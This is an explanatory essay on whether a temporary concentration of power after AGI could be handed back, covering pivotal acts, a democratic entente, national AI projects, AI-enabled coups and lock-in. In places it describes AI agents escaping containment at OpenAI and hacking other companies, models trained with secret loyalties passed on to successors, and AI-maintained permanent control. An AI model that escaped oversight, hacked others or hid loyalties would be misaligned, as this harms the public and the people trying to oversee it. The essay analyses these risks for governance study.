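# Is a temporary concentration of power acceptable as a bridge to pluralism after AGI?

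## The case for taking control first and sharing it later

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful work at least as well and as cheaply as people. Some people who expect AGI think one developer, government or coalition may have to hold dominant power for a time so that the world survives the transition, and can then share that power. Whether this is acceptable depends heavily on whether the power is later shared. A holder that intends to give up power may change its mind. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, but AGI could do the work of all three.

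Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Many researchers expect it to follow AGI quickly through an intelligence explosion, very fast progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development down. A developer that went through an intelligence explosion some months before everyone else might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else. A later handover of power should restore pluralism, in which many people and institutions hold real power and can pursue different aims.

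The debate also relies on the term "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful friendly machine. Bostrom stresses that independent people could still pursue different goals within a singleton, as they do in a liberal democracy. Some pluralism can therefore survive under a singleton, but only with the highest-level agency's permission unless the inhabitants control that agency.

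Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that defeat a world of independent states, above all dangerous arms races. He worries that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it. When a single state goes bad, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can copy a better neighbour. A singleton faces none of these correctives, and with good enough surveillance it might remain stable forever. Anyone who holds dominant power during the AGI transition is a singleton, or close to it, for as long as the arrangement lasts, so outside pressure would do little to end that arrangement.

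### Four premises

The argument for taking control first needs four things to be true:

1. Without concentrated control, the transition to AGI is likely to end in disaster.
2. Someone can gain that control.
3. The holder will want to give it up.
4. If the holder does not want to, others can still compel it.

Someone who takes control temporarily will give it up if they reliably want to or if others can force them to. Either would be enough if anyone could be sure of it. Since nobody can, the case for taking control first depends on having both, in case one fails. This is a problem for the argument because the more complete the control that averts the disaster, the fewer people are left who could take it back.

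### The pivotal act and the stable period

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out the earliest developed version of this argument. He expects that an AGI with the wrong aims would kill everyone, and that many groups will be able to build AGI within months or a couple of years of the first. In his view, one developer's caution is therefore not enough, because a careless developer will soon build AGI too. The careful developer has to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", one large action that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world.

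Yudkowsky does not believe that a mild version exists. In a passage that the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that preventing every other AGI takes a lot of power, and that "nothing which can do that is passively safe in virtue of its weakness". Not every proposal involves force. One that circulated among MIRI's researchers was to have an AGI copy fifty scientists into software and run them at ten thousand times normal speed, so that they could do decades of safety research before anyone else came close to building AGI. But most of the debate has been about forcibly shutting down all the other projects.

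MIRI (2017) made the act one step in a longer plan, reasoning backwards from the outcome it wanted. Humanity should eventually work out what the best long-run future is. Nobody can say much about that with confidence now, and anyone who rushes to fix an answer will probably make catastrophic mistakes. People therefore first need a stable period in which to improve their judgment and solve the harder parts of alignment (getting an AI to pursue its makers' aims). The acute danger has to end before that period can begin, because people make irreversible decisions badly under that kind of time pressure. Ending the danger takes some new technology, and MIRI thought AGI was the most likely way to get one soon enough. The AGI should be minimal, meaning fully aligned but no more capable than the job requires.

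The sequence usefully separates stopping the danger from deciding the future, but MIRI said little about power. It wanted the project in charge to have "trustworthy command" and "a commitment to the common good", and listed these alongside good security and adequate resources, as properties a project either has or lacks. It believed no existing project met all its conditions. It did not say how long the stable period should last or who would have the authority to declare it over.

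### Soares on rule by a few

The obvious objection is that a handful of people would control everyone's fate. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, conceded much of this in 2022. He wrote that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but none exists, so the job falls to whoever is there. He agreed that it would be wrong for a small group to decide how the future goes. In his view, the group should stabilize the situation, then hand that decision to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth, without shaping the result.

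Soares gave several reasons to expect people in that position to do so, and they are of uneven quality. One is that once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, humanity can research and weigh its options for as long as it likes before committing to anything, and human science has a good record on problems that looked hard. This makes it plausible that people could find a good process, but it has no bearing on whether the holder of power would submit to one. The absence of rivals that gives humanity time also frees the holder from any deadline. Soares added that alignment researchers had already made progress on how to pass the decision along and that the problem did not seem especially tricky. Perhaps so, but designing a fair procedure is easier than getting the holder to accept its result, and nobody has tried such a procedure on a party that could overrule it.

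Soares's claim about selection is more interesting. He expected that any group competent and sane enough to solve alignment and end the danger would also tend to be willing to give up power. But if alignment turns out to be easier than MIRI believed, ordinary ambitious people can solve it too. The selection also applies to researchers, whereas the power would belong to whoever commands them: a chief executive, a board, or a government that has taken over the project.

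Soares also thought that most people would, on reflection, rather leave room for moral progress than freeze today's morals, just as nobody now would want the Romans to have frozen theirs. That is a good argument against lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-run future can hardly change. It is a weaker argument for giving up power, because a ruler can stay in power and still keep an open mind about ethics. A conscientious ruler may even have respectable reasons to stay, since keeping the future open means declining to rule out for good that somebody might choose torture on a vast scale.

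Finally, Soares pointed to the researchers he knew, who took egalitarianism and moral humility for granted and held that it should not matter which of them did the job. This is some evidence about a small community that had no such power, but weaker evidence about the companies that were likely to build AGI. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch observed with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share the philosophy of pivotal acts.

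Everything in Soares's reply supports the premise that the holder will want to give up power. He said almost nothing about a holder who no longer wants to, and a group that can shut down every rival project can probably also block an attempt to remove it from power.

### Objections to the single decisive act

Critch's main objection to taking control first is about what the plan does to a developer years before anyone has an AGI. He accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets careless projects run, one of them probably will. But he denies that a developer should therefore plan to shut the others down by force. A developer with that plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions stop cooperating with it, and its own staff trust each other less as the team grows. If they ever gain the power to carry out the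 plan, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.

Critch argues that when employees change jobs, rivals learn of a developer's plan to take control, fear for their own safety, and take more risks to build AGI first. If he is right, the plan causes some of the racing used to justify it, even if the developer sincerely intends to hand power back. He accepts humanity keeping some emergency means of shutting down runaway AI, but objects to AGI developers planning to build it themselves.

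In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch recommends that worried developers use evidence to persuade outsiders instead. Before it reaches AGI, a company will probably build things that outsiders had thought impossible. It can demonstrate them to neutral but influential people, who can then help to bring in regulation. A commenter under the essay called this the biggest crux. According to the commenter, people who favour pivotal acts picture a world where most organizations do not care about extinction, and assigning the problem to the United Nations is no use if nobody can get it to care. "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, the commenter wrote. On this view, supporters of pivotal acts disagree with Critch because they are much more pessimistic about persuasion, not because they have committed a fallacy.

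Events in 2026 suggest that outsiders can come to care about AI risk, contrary to what the pessimists expected. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. In September, an Anthropic researcher's resignation post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls and asked for practical solutions to match. No halt has followed so far, and Jurkovic thinks that in many scenarios there are six to twelve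 months left to arrange one.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of course but wants many states and companies to carry it out piece by piece, each in its own jurisdiction. His example is a kind of immune system for the internet, with much stronger security everywhere and a distributed means of switching off rogue AI. He argues only that a shared process causes less alarm than one laboratory's plan to change the whole world, and does not predict that it will succeed.

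Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run this system, how they would monitor every computer, what they would do to countries that refused, and whether anyone could be sure that such a power "stays friendly to its citizens". He added that a plan sounds less frightening while it is vague. His concern is fair, because many people can build a system that only a few then operate. But the same questions apply more strongly to whoever carries out a pivotal act, because in Critch's version several parties at least start out owning parts of the machinery, and each could withhold its part.

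In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm and also expects governments to find it very hard to agree not to build powerful AI, but he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AI can reduce the danger gradually, through contributions that add up even if none is decisive. It can speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy" (roughly, the unclaimed resources and openings) that might otherwise help a hostile AI grow.

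Christiano also objects that a laboratory with overwhelming force could "arbitrarily dictate a new world order", even if it intended only a limited policy such as restricting access to powerful computers. Existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over covertly and how strongly governments would respond. A policy success on the necessary scale would be unusual in history, but Christiano gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives to survival by any route.

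Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly AI improves. Christiano expects AI to get better at research gradually, so that by the time one system could overpower everyone, other systems would already have transformed science. If he is right, it would be hard for anyone to get far enough ahead to take control, and there would be less need for anyone to do so. If one project instead leaps ahead of all the others, the case for a pivotal act is stronger, and the danger from whoever performs it is greater.

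### MIRI's turn to an international halt

In 2023, MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss human extinction. In 2024, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

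Under the halt, people would still end the acute danger first and then take their time. But governments would impose it by agreement, before anyone has an AGI to impose it with, so it need not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Enforcement would still take power, so Yudkowsky's questions to Critch about who controls the enforcers now apply to MIRI as well.

MIRI's governance researchers have since developed the proposal in more detail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except an internationally coordinated halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts terms for such a halt, with legal prohibitions on dangerous research and several overlapping methods of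 verification. When Scher and colleagues published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they judged that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, that progress in AI could weaken it, and that the political will did not yet exist.

MIRI has held to this position through 2026. In May, MIRI (2026) repeated its claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. By October, it was circulating a memo of statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in China as evidence that Beijing would be willing to talk.

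The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that until about 2023 people in AI safety mostly prepared for a world in which a careful leader makes good use of its lead, and that they have since increasingly worked toward a global pause. He still thinks a pause offers the best chance of survival. If it fails, he wants the leading companies to be ready to stop development for as long as their lead lasts and spend that time on alignment research. This requires less than a pivotal act, since the leader need not stop anyone else, but it still depends on who is ahead.

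Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the United States should pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, with MIRI's agreement as one model. The fallback is to resume development only if China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States can manage without losing to China. One government, perhaps with its allies, would then hold the lead and decide when to give it up.

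## Control by a coalition of democracies or one national project

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would get ahead in powerful AI and share the benefits with other countries on certain conditions. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks.

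### How the entente would work

In Amodei's proposal, the coalition first secures its own access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to both. It then scales up quickly to gain a clear advantage in AI and uses this to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. As the carrot, it offers a share in the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. The United States made a similar offer in the 1950s under Atoms for Peace, when it shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Eventually the remaining adversaries are so isolated that they do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

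Amodei wrote that the coalition needs a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". He meant that a short lead might be enough for the plan to succeed. He hoped the coalition could turn that lead into a durable advantage, and he did not promise that it would later give it up. His best case is an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* likewise describes Amodei's essay as a vision of AI "perhaps even securing the long-term hegemony of Western democracies".

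The entente is a weaker example of temporary power than its supporters may assume. Several elected governments would hold the power, which is more plural than one laboratory, and outsiders could join. But Amodei offered newcomers the benefits of AI without saying they would get any control over it. He also didn't say who could declare an end to the coalition's special position.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei estimates that denying China chips can slow it by a few years at most, because it will eventually make its own. But he also warns that in an intelligence explosion, whoever is ahead may pull further ahead and become very hard to catch. Depending on which effect is stronger, the coalition could lose its lead within a few years or keep it indefinitely, whatever its members intend.

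### Amodei's limits on democracies

By January 2026, Amodei had become more worried about the coalition's members. He still wanted the United States and its allies to achieve predominance in powerful AI so they could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. But he ranked democracies second among the actors who might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party. He ranked non-democratic countries with large data centres third and AI companies fourth, and admitted that the last was awkward for him to say as the head of an AI company.

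Amodei's reason is that the people who carry out repression are only willing to be so inhumane. Democracies also have laws and norms that stop governments from turning the army and intelligence services on the population. AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around these safeguards as well as people's unwillingness to take part. His main fear about AI weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

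Amodei therefore wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. Existing law may not be enough to prevent them. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaching the constitution, and AI could now infer citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment. Fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate uses, so he asks for close scrutiny of both, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

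*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) made the limits more specific. Amodei suggested that judges or a legal review panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that Congress should ban using them against Americans. He also proposed that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. These are his most useful proposals for handover, because they give people outside the executive their own ways to check it. But governments would have to impose these limits on themselves, preferably before they have the weapons.

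In the same essay, Amodei wrote that coalition members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules and use AI to defend one another, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies, then admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. It would contain and outcompete any regimes that stayed committed to repression.

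Universal membership in the coalition is the closest any of Amodei's essays comes to an end point. It would end the division between insiders and outsiders, but the United States could still dominate the other members. In June 2026, Washington used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for a few weeks. The US official Jacob Helberg defended the curbs as a way to protect infrastructure, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep...* (2026). The curbs may well have served that purpose, but a partner that relies on models Washington can switch off is poorly placed to demand that Washington hand over power.

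### Slowing down without losing the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he thought that a more capable version of the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

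Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for alignment research while preserving the American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and setting speed limits on self-improving AI. He also backed three bills on chip controls, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

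It is unclear whether the lead is big enough for this. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research institute Forethought. The American lead in research is only a few months, but the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, which Parrack counts as a lead of several years. If this is right, the coalition could be careful and remain dominant, which is good for safety but could also prolong its dominance.

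The lead also depends on policy that Washington may change. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes American policy on technology controls as divided between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, and considers an outcome somewhere between the two most likely.

Karpf (2026) questions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, under the White House accord of September 2026, the companies are to press ahead and regulate themselves. Amodei wants binding law instead, which answers part of Karpf's objection.

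### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for a single American project in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected the US government to become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) from Chinese spies, and that nobody should want a start-up to command such powerful weapons. The leading laboratories would in effect merge into a government project, with close allies as partners. He wanted a comfortable lead, such as two years rather than two months, because a country with the shorter lead probably could not stop to fix a safety problem.

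Once the United States was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence, it would offer China a deal. The United States would stay out of China's internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules against the technology's spread. The deal would end the race, but someone would have to enforce the rules, so American dominance would continue with no fixed end.

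Aschenbrenner trusts the constitution, the courts and an established chain of command more than he trusts a company's chief executive. That comparison seems reasonable, but he also explains how a dictator with superintelligence could rule through perfectly loyal machines and never face a mutiny, and a president in charge of the project would have the same machines. Researchers at Forethought later made this kind of danger central to their case against a single Western project.

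In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies top national priority. Power would lie with the executive and its contractors. The recommendation set no time limit or condition for ending the arrangement, and did not cover what the United States should do with AGI after acquiring it. Even the original Manhattan Project led to the Baruch Plan, a failed American offer to put atomic energy under international control.

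OpenAI also wants democracies to lead, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called in 2024 for an American-led coalition of like-minded countries to keep authoritarian governments from getting ahead. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Altman's proposal is compatible with that promise if the coalition shares its lead widely enough. But private American companies would hold much of the power, alongside the governments that support and regulate them, with no stated time limit. Altman suggested that an international body might help set norms, but he did not make the coalition's lead conditional on that body's approval.

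OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project has compatible values and comes close to building AGI first. This would reduce racing but leave fewer independent developers. OpenAI would also decide whether the other project qualified and when a concentration of power had become undue.

### Whether rivals would accept it

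These plans assume that the winner can control what it builds. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, disputes this in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024). He argues that the entente is against American security interests, whatever one's view of China, because researchers are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and no country wins a race to build a technology that can't be controlled. He recommends that the United States and China each impose binding safety standards on their own companies and develop narrower AI tools that they can control. Neither would need to trust the other, since neither government wants to lose power to a machine built by its own industry.

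If nobody can solve the control problem in time, Tegmark is right that a lead is worth nothing. Amodei thinks careful developers can solve it, and he wrote his pacing essays partly to give them time. Bauschard complains that Amodei warns about AI escaping human control but treats the same systems as obedient instruments whenever he discusses China. This is not quite fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks too, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they avoided those risks. But a democratic coalition that expects to use AI for military superiority has to avoid the same risks first.

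Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that rivals would try to stop any one state from building a monopoly on superintelligence. Rivals would spy on the project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, and if necessary attack its data centres or power supply. A Manhattan-style project would be too large to hide and would invite this response. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It recommends that states rely on this standoff for deterrence while they keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and compete in less destabilizing ways.

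This deterrent works only if rivals notice a bid for dominance in time and can stop it. A vast new facility is easier to detect and stop than a software improvement that spreads across existing data centres. But even a moderate chance of sabotage makes the entente considerably more dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before an American advantage became durable. The more permanent the lead looks, the stronger China's reason to act early, so the coalition would be safer if China believed it would later hand over power.

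China's official position is that no country should seek hegemony in AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and favoured governance through the United Nations. This position suits a country that is behind and does not commit Beijing to sharing power at home, but it suggests that China would object to the entente. Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed a slowdown along with withholding chips, stopping smuggling and restricting remote access to data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

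Amodei has a good reply to those who prefer a balance of power, which is that deterrence between states doesn't protect people from their own governments. He argues that even if several states had powerful AI and none could overcome the others, each could still repress its own people, who would find it very hard to overthrow their government without powerful AI of their own. He compares the result to the rival blocs of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

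But if this reply is right, the coalition could not stand down once the world was safely through the transition. To stop autocracies from using AI against their own people, it would have to stay dominant until every one of them had changed. It would also have to interfere in their internal affairs, which Aschenbrenner's offer to China rules out. So the strongest argument for predominance over parity is also a reason for the coalition to keep its predominance.

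### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The entente also depends on democracies being trustworthy with power. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and objects to his supplying AI to the American military under its present leadership. His answer is that democracies should accept limits. Anthropic has since tried to get its own government to accept two of them.

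Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

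The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and treated that ability as grounds for upholding the designation. The argument has some merit, because voters can't remove a supplier as they can a government, and a company that could change or withdraw a model during a war would have a kind of power that Amodei wants others to watch. But Amodei fears a government that needs nobody else's cooperation, and a developer that can refuse is one of the few parties whose cooperation it might still need. One company's refusal won't restrain the government much, though, if other developers will supply the same capability without conditions.

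Legislation would be a better safeguard than a supplier's contract, and Amodei's June proposals would put several of these limits into law. The administration, which has refused to accept restrictions from Anthropic, would probably have to support the proposals or at least not oppose them. Amodei also says that every member of the coalition must have safeguards of this kind. By that standard the United States may not qualify, though the coalition could hardly do without it.

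## How temporary control could become permanent

Dominant powers have usually lost their dominance eventually. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself show that anyone will be permanently disempowered. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual checks on power would fail. The best explanation so far is that most of those checks depend on a ruler needing other people, and AGI could remove that need.

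### Why rulers have needed other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the premise that even dictators have limited power because they depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

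Rulers who depend on their citizens also have a selfish reason to treat them well. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours explains in *Extreme power concentration* that happy and healthy citizens work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose that reason. And if machines did all the economic and military work, people would have no labour to withhold and could not match the state's force in an uprising.

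A ruler wouldn't need to automate everything first. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

### Loyal AI, secret loyalties and exclusive access

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup more likely, even in an established democracy.

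One way temporary control could become permanent is through an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. This wouldn't happen automatically, since many people will want military and government AI to follow the law. But heads of state have legitimate authority, and it is hard to specify what an AI system should do when a president's order conflicts with a statute, or when a court and the executive disagree about what is legal. An army that fears falling behind a rival may deploy AI before anyone has settled these questions.

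AI could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies. An executive who has replaced the staff with obedient AI could have it pass a hidden loyalty on to later systems without any other human knowing. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, hiding a loyalty in a prominent model took a lot of technical work, and the deceptions researchers had trained into models were easy to discover. Both hiding and detecting loyalties should become easier, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking.

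Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. If everyone had AI that excelled at strategy, persuasion and hacking, different groups could keep each other in check. But Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow, because rising costs will leave fewer leading developers and each developer will need fewer human researchers. Exclusive access also makes the other dangers worse, since nobody else has the means to find a hidden loyalty.

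Some researchers think countermeasures could reduce the risk of a coup to very low levels if work on them starts early, partly because many leaders would never consider seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity. But a plan for temporary concentration gives whoever holds dominant power during the transition exclusive access to advanced AI from the start. They also have an easier task than a coup leader, because they are already in charge and only need to find reasons to stay.

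### Exclusive access in 2026

In the United States, the gap between insiders and everyone else has begun to open, mostly for safety reasons. On June 2, 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order on the most advanced AI models. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order tells the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and design a framework that developers can join voluntarily. The government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

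The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that it builds the structure a mandatory system would need. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August, the administration reportedly finalized the framework and declined to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only".

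A government has good reason to learn what a model can do before criminals get it. A 30-day head start is also far from a decisive strategic advantage, and several companies still compete. But one executive branch now influences who gets the strongest systems first, under rules the public cannot read.

The companies may widen the gap themselves. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released, and that some are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping it internal also does nothing to limit the company's power. A developer gives up some of its advantage if it stops training stronger models, but adds to that advantage if it keeps training them and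 uses them only in-house, however responsible its motives.

### One western project or several

If a few companies already have such a large advantage over the public, merging them would make it larger. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson consider what would change if a single project did all the pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model) in the United States and allied countries.

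Western companies would no longer race each other. But regulation could also slow that race, and competition has some safety benefits because companies scrutinize their rivals' systems and want to look more responsible than them. The race with China could ease or intensify. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to slow down later. But China might centralize in response, and pausing would be politically harder for a project created to beat China.

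The effect on security is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it sooner and with more effort.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that merging the projects would concentrate power. The merged project would have no rival with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no competing products to force it to sell access to its best models. The project and the US government would also become less independent of each other.

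Their tentative best guess is that centralizing does more harm than good because of this concentration, but they stress that this is very unclear. They could be wrong if the government cannot secure several projects at once, if regulation fails to restrain racing, or if China cannot speed up much. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

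Their most important point about a temporary monopoly is that the checks on it would be easier to reverse than the pressure of competition. A government could require the single project to share its models, publish its capabilities and stay out of politics, but these checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company with rivals loses customers if it stops selling its best model, whoever is in office. A monopoly would lose much less, so the public would have to rely on the officials who made the rule to enforce it. Competition can also fail, because companies can collude or one can pull far ahead, but nobody can abolish it just by changing a policy inside one project.

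The best reply came from a commenter on the essay, who argued that every attempt to build AGI is a gamble, so more projects increase the total risk. If each project had an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophically misaligned AI, for example, five projects would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one. If destroying is easier than defending, as the commenter believes, a well-behaved AI that arrives three months earlier may not be able to undo the damage.

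Defenders of the essay answered that with five developers there are five chances that a competent one might rescue the others, either by solving alignment or by producing evidence of danger that convinces regulators. That seems reasonable while mistakes are recoverable, but much less so once a single mistake could kill everyone. However, the number of chances for such a mistake depends on how many dangerous systems people train, and one project can train many. A regulator whose approval was required for each training run could limit that number while leaving several companies in existence. It would still hold a lot of power, but it would not be the only body with advanced AI.

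### How long control could last

Even entrenched regimes have been temporary so far, because they have always decayed eventually. But Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that does not decay for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

To make its control permanent, an institution would first have to preserve its values. It could store them as a detailed text or as an AI mind that can judge new cases, and keep copies in many places. Digital error correction would prevent the gradual corruption that affects traditions, because the chance that random damage alters most of the copies falls exponentially with the number of copies.

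The institution would then give every essential task to AI systems that hold those values. Their values may drift as they learn, so the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask for its judgment, or take a majority vote among copies with different experiences.

Lastly, an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could stop anyone from building a rival. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that even assigning one AI to watch each person would use only a small fraction of a post-AGI economy's output, though they doubt so much surveillance would be necessary.

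They also examine why governments have fallen: foreign powers invaded, leaders died, new technology changed people's values, and supporters or subjects rebelled. All of these would threaten a dominant institution run by AI much less. Death may matter less than one would expect. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that, without ageing, the average dictator would rule for only about four more years. If that is right, other people remove most dictators long before old age does, so a ruler who no longer depends on people is more worrying than one who is immortal.

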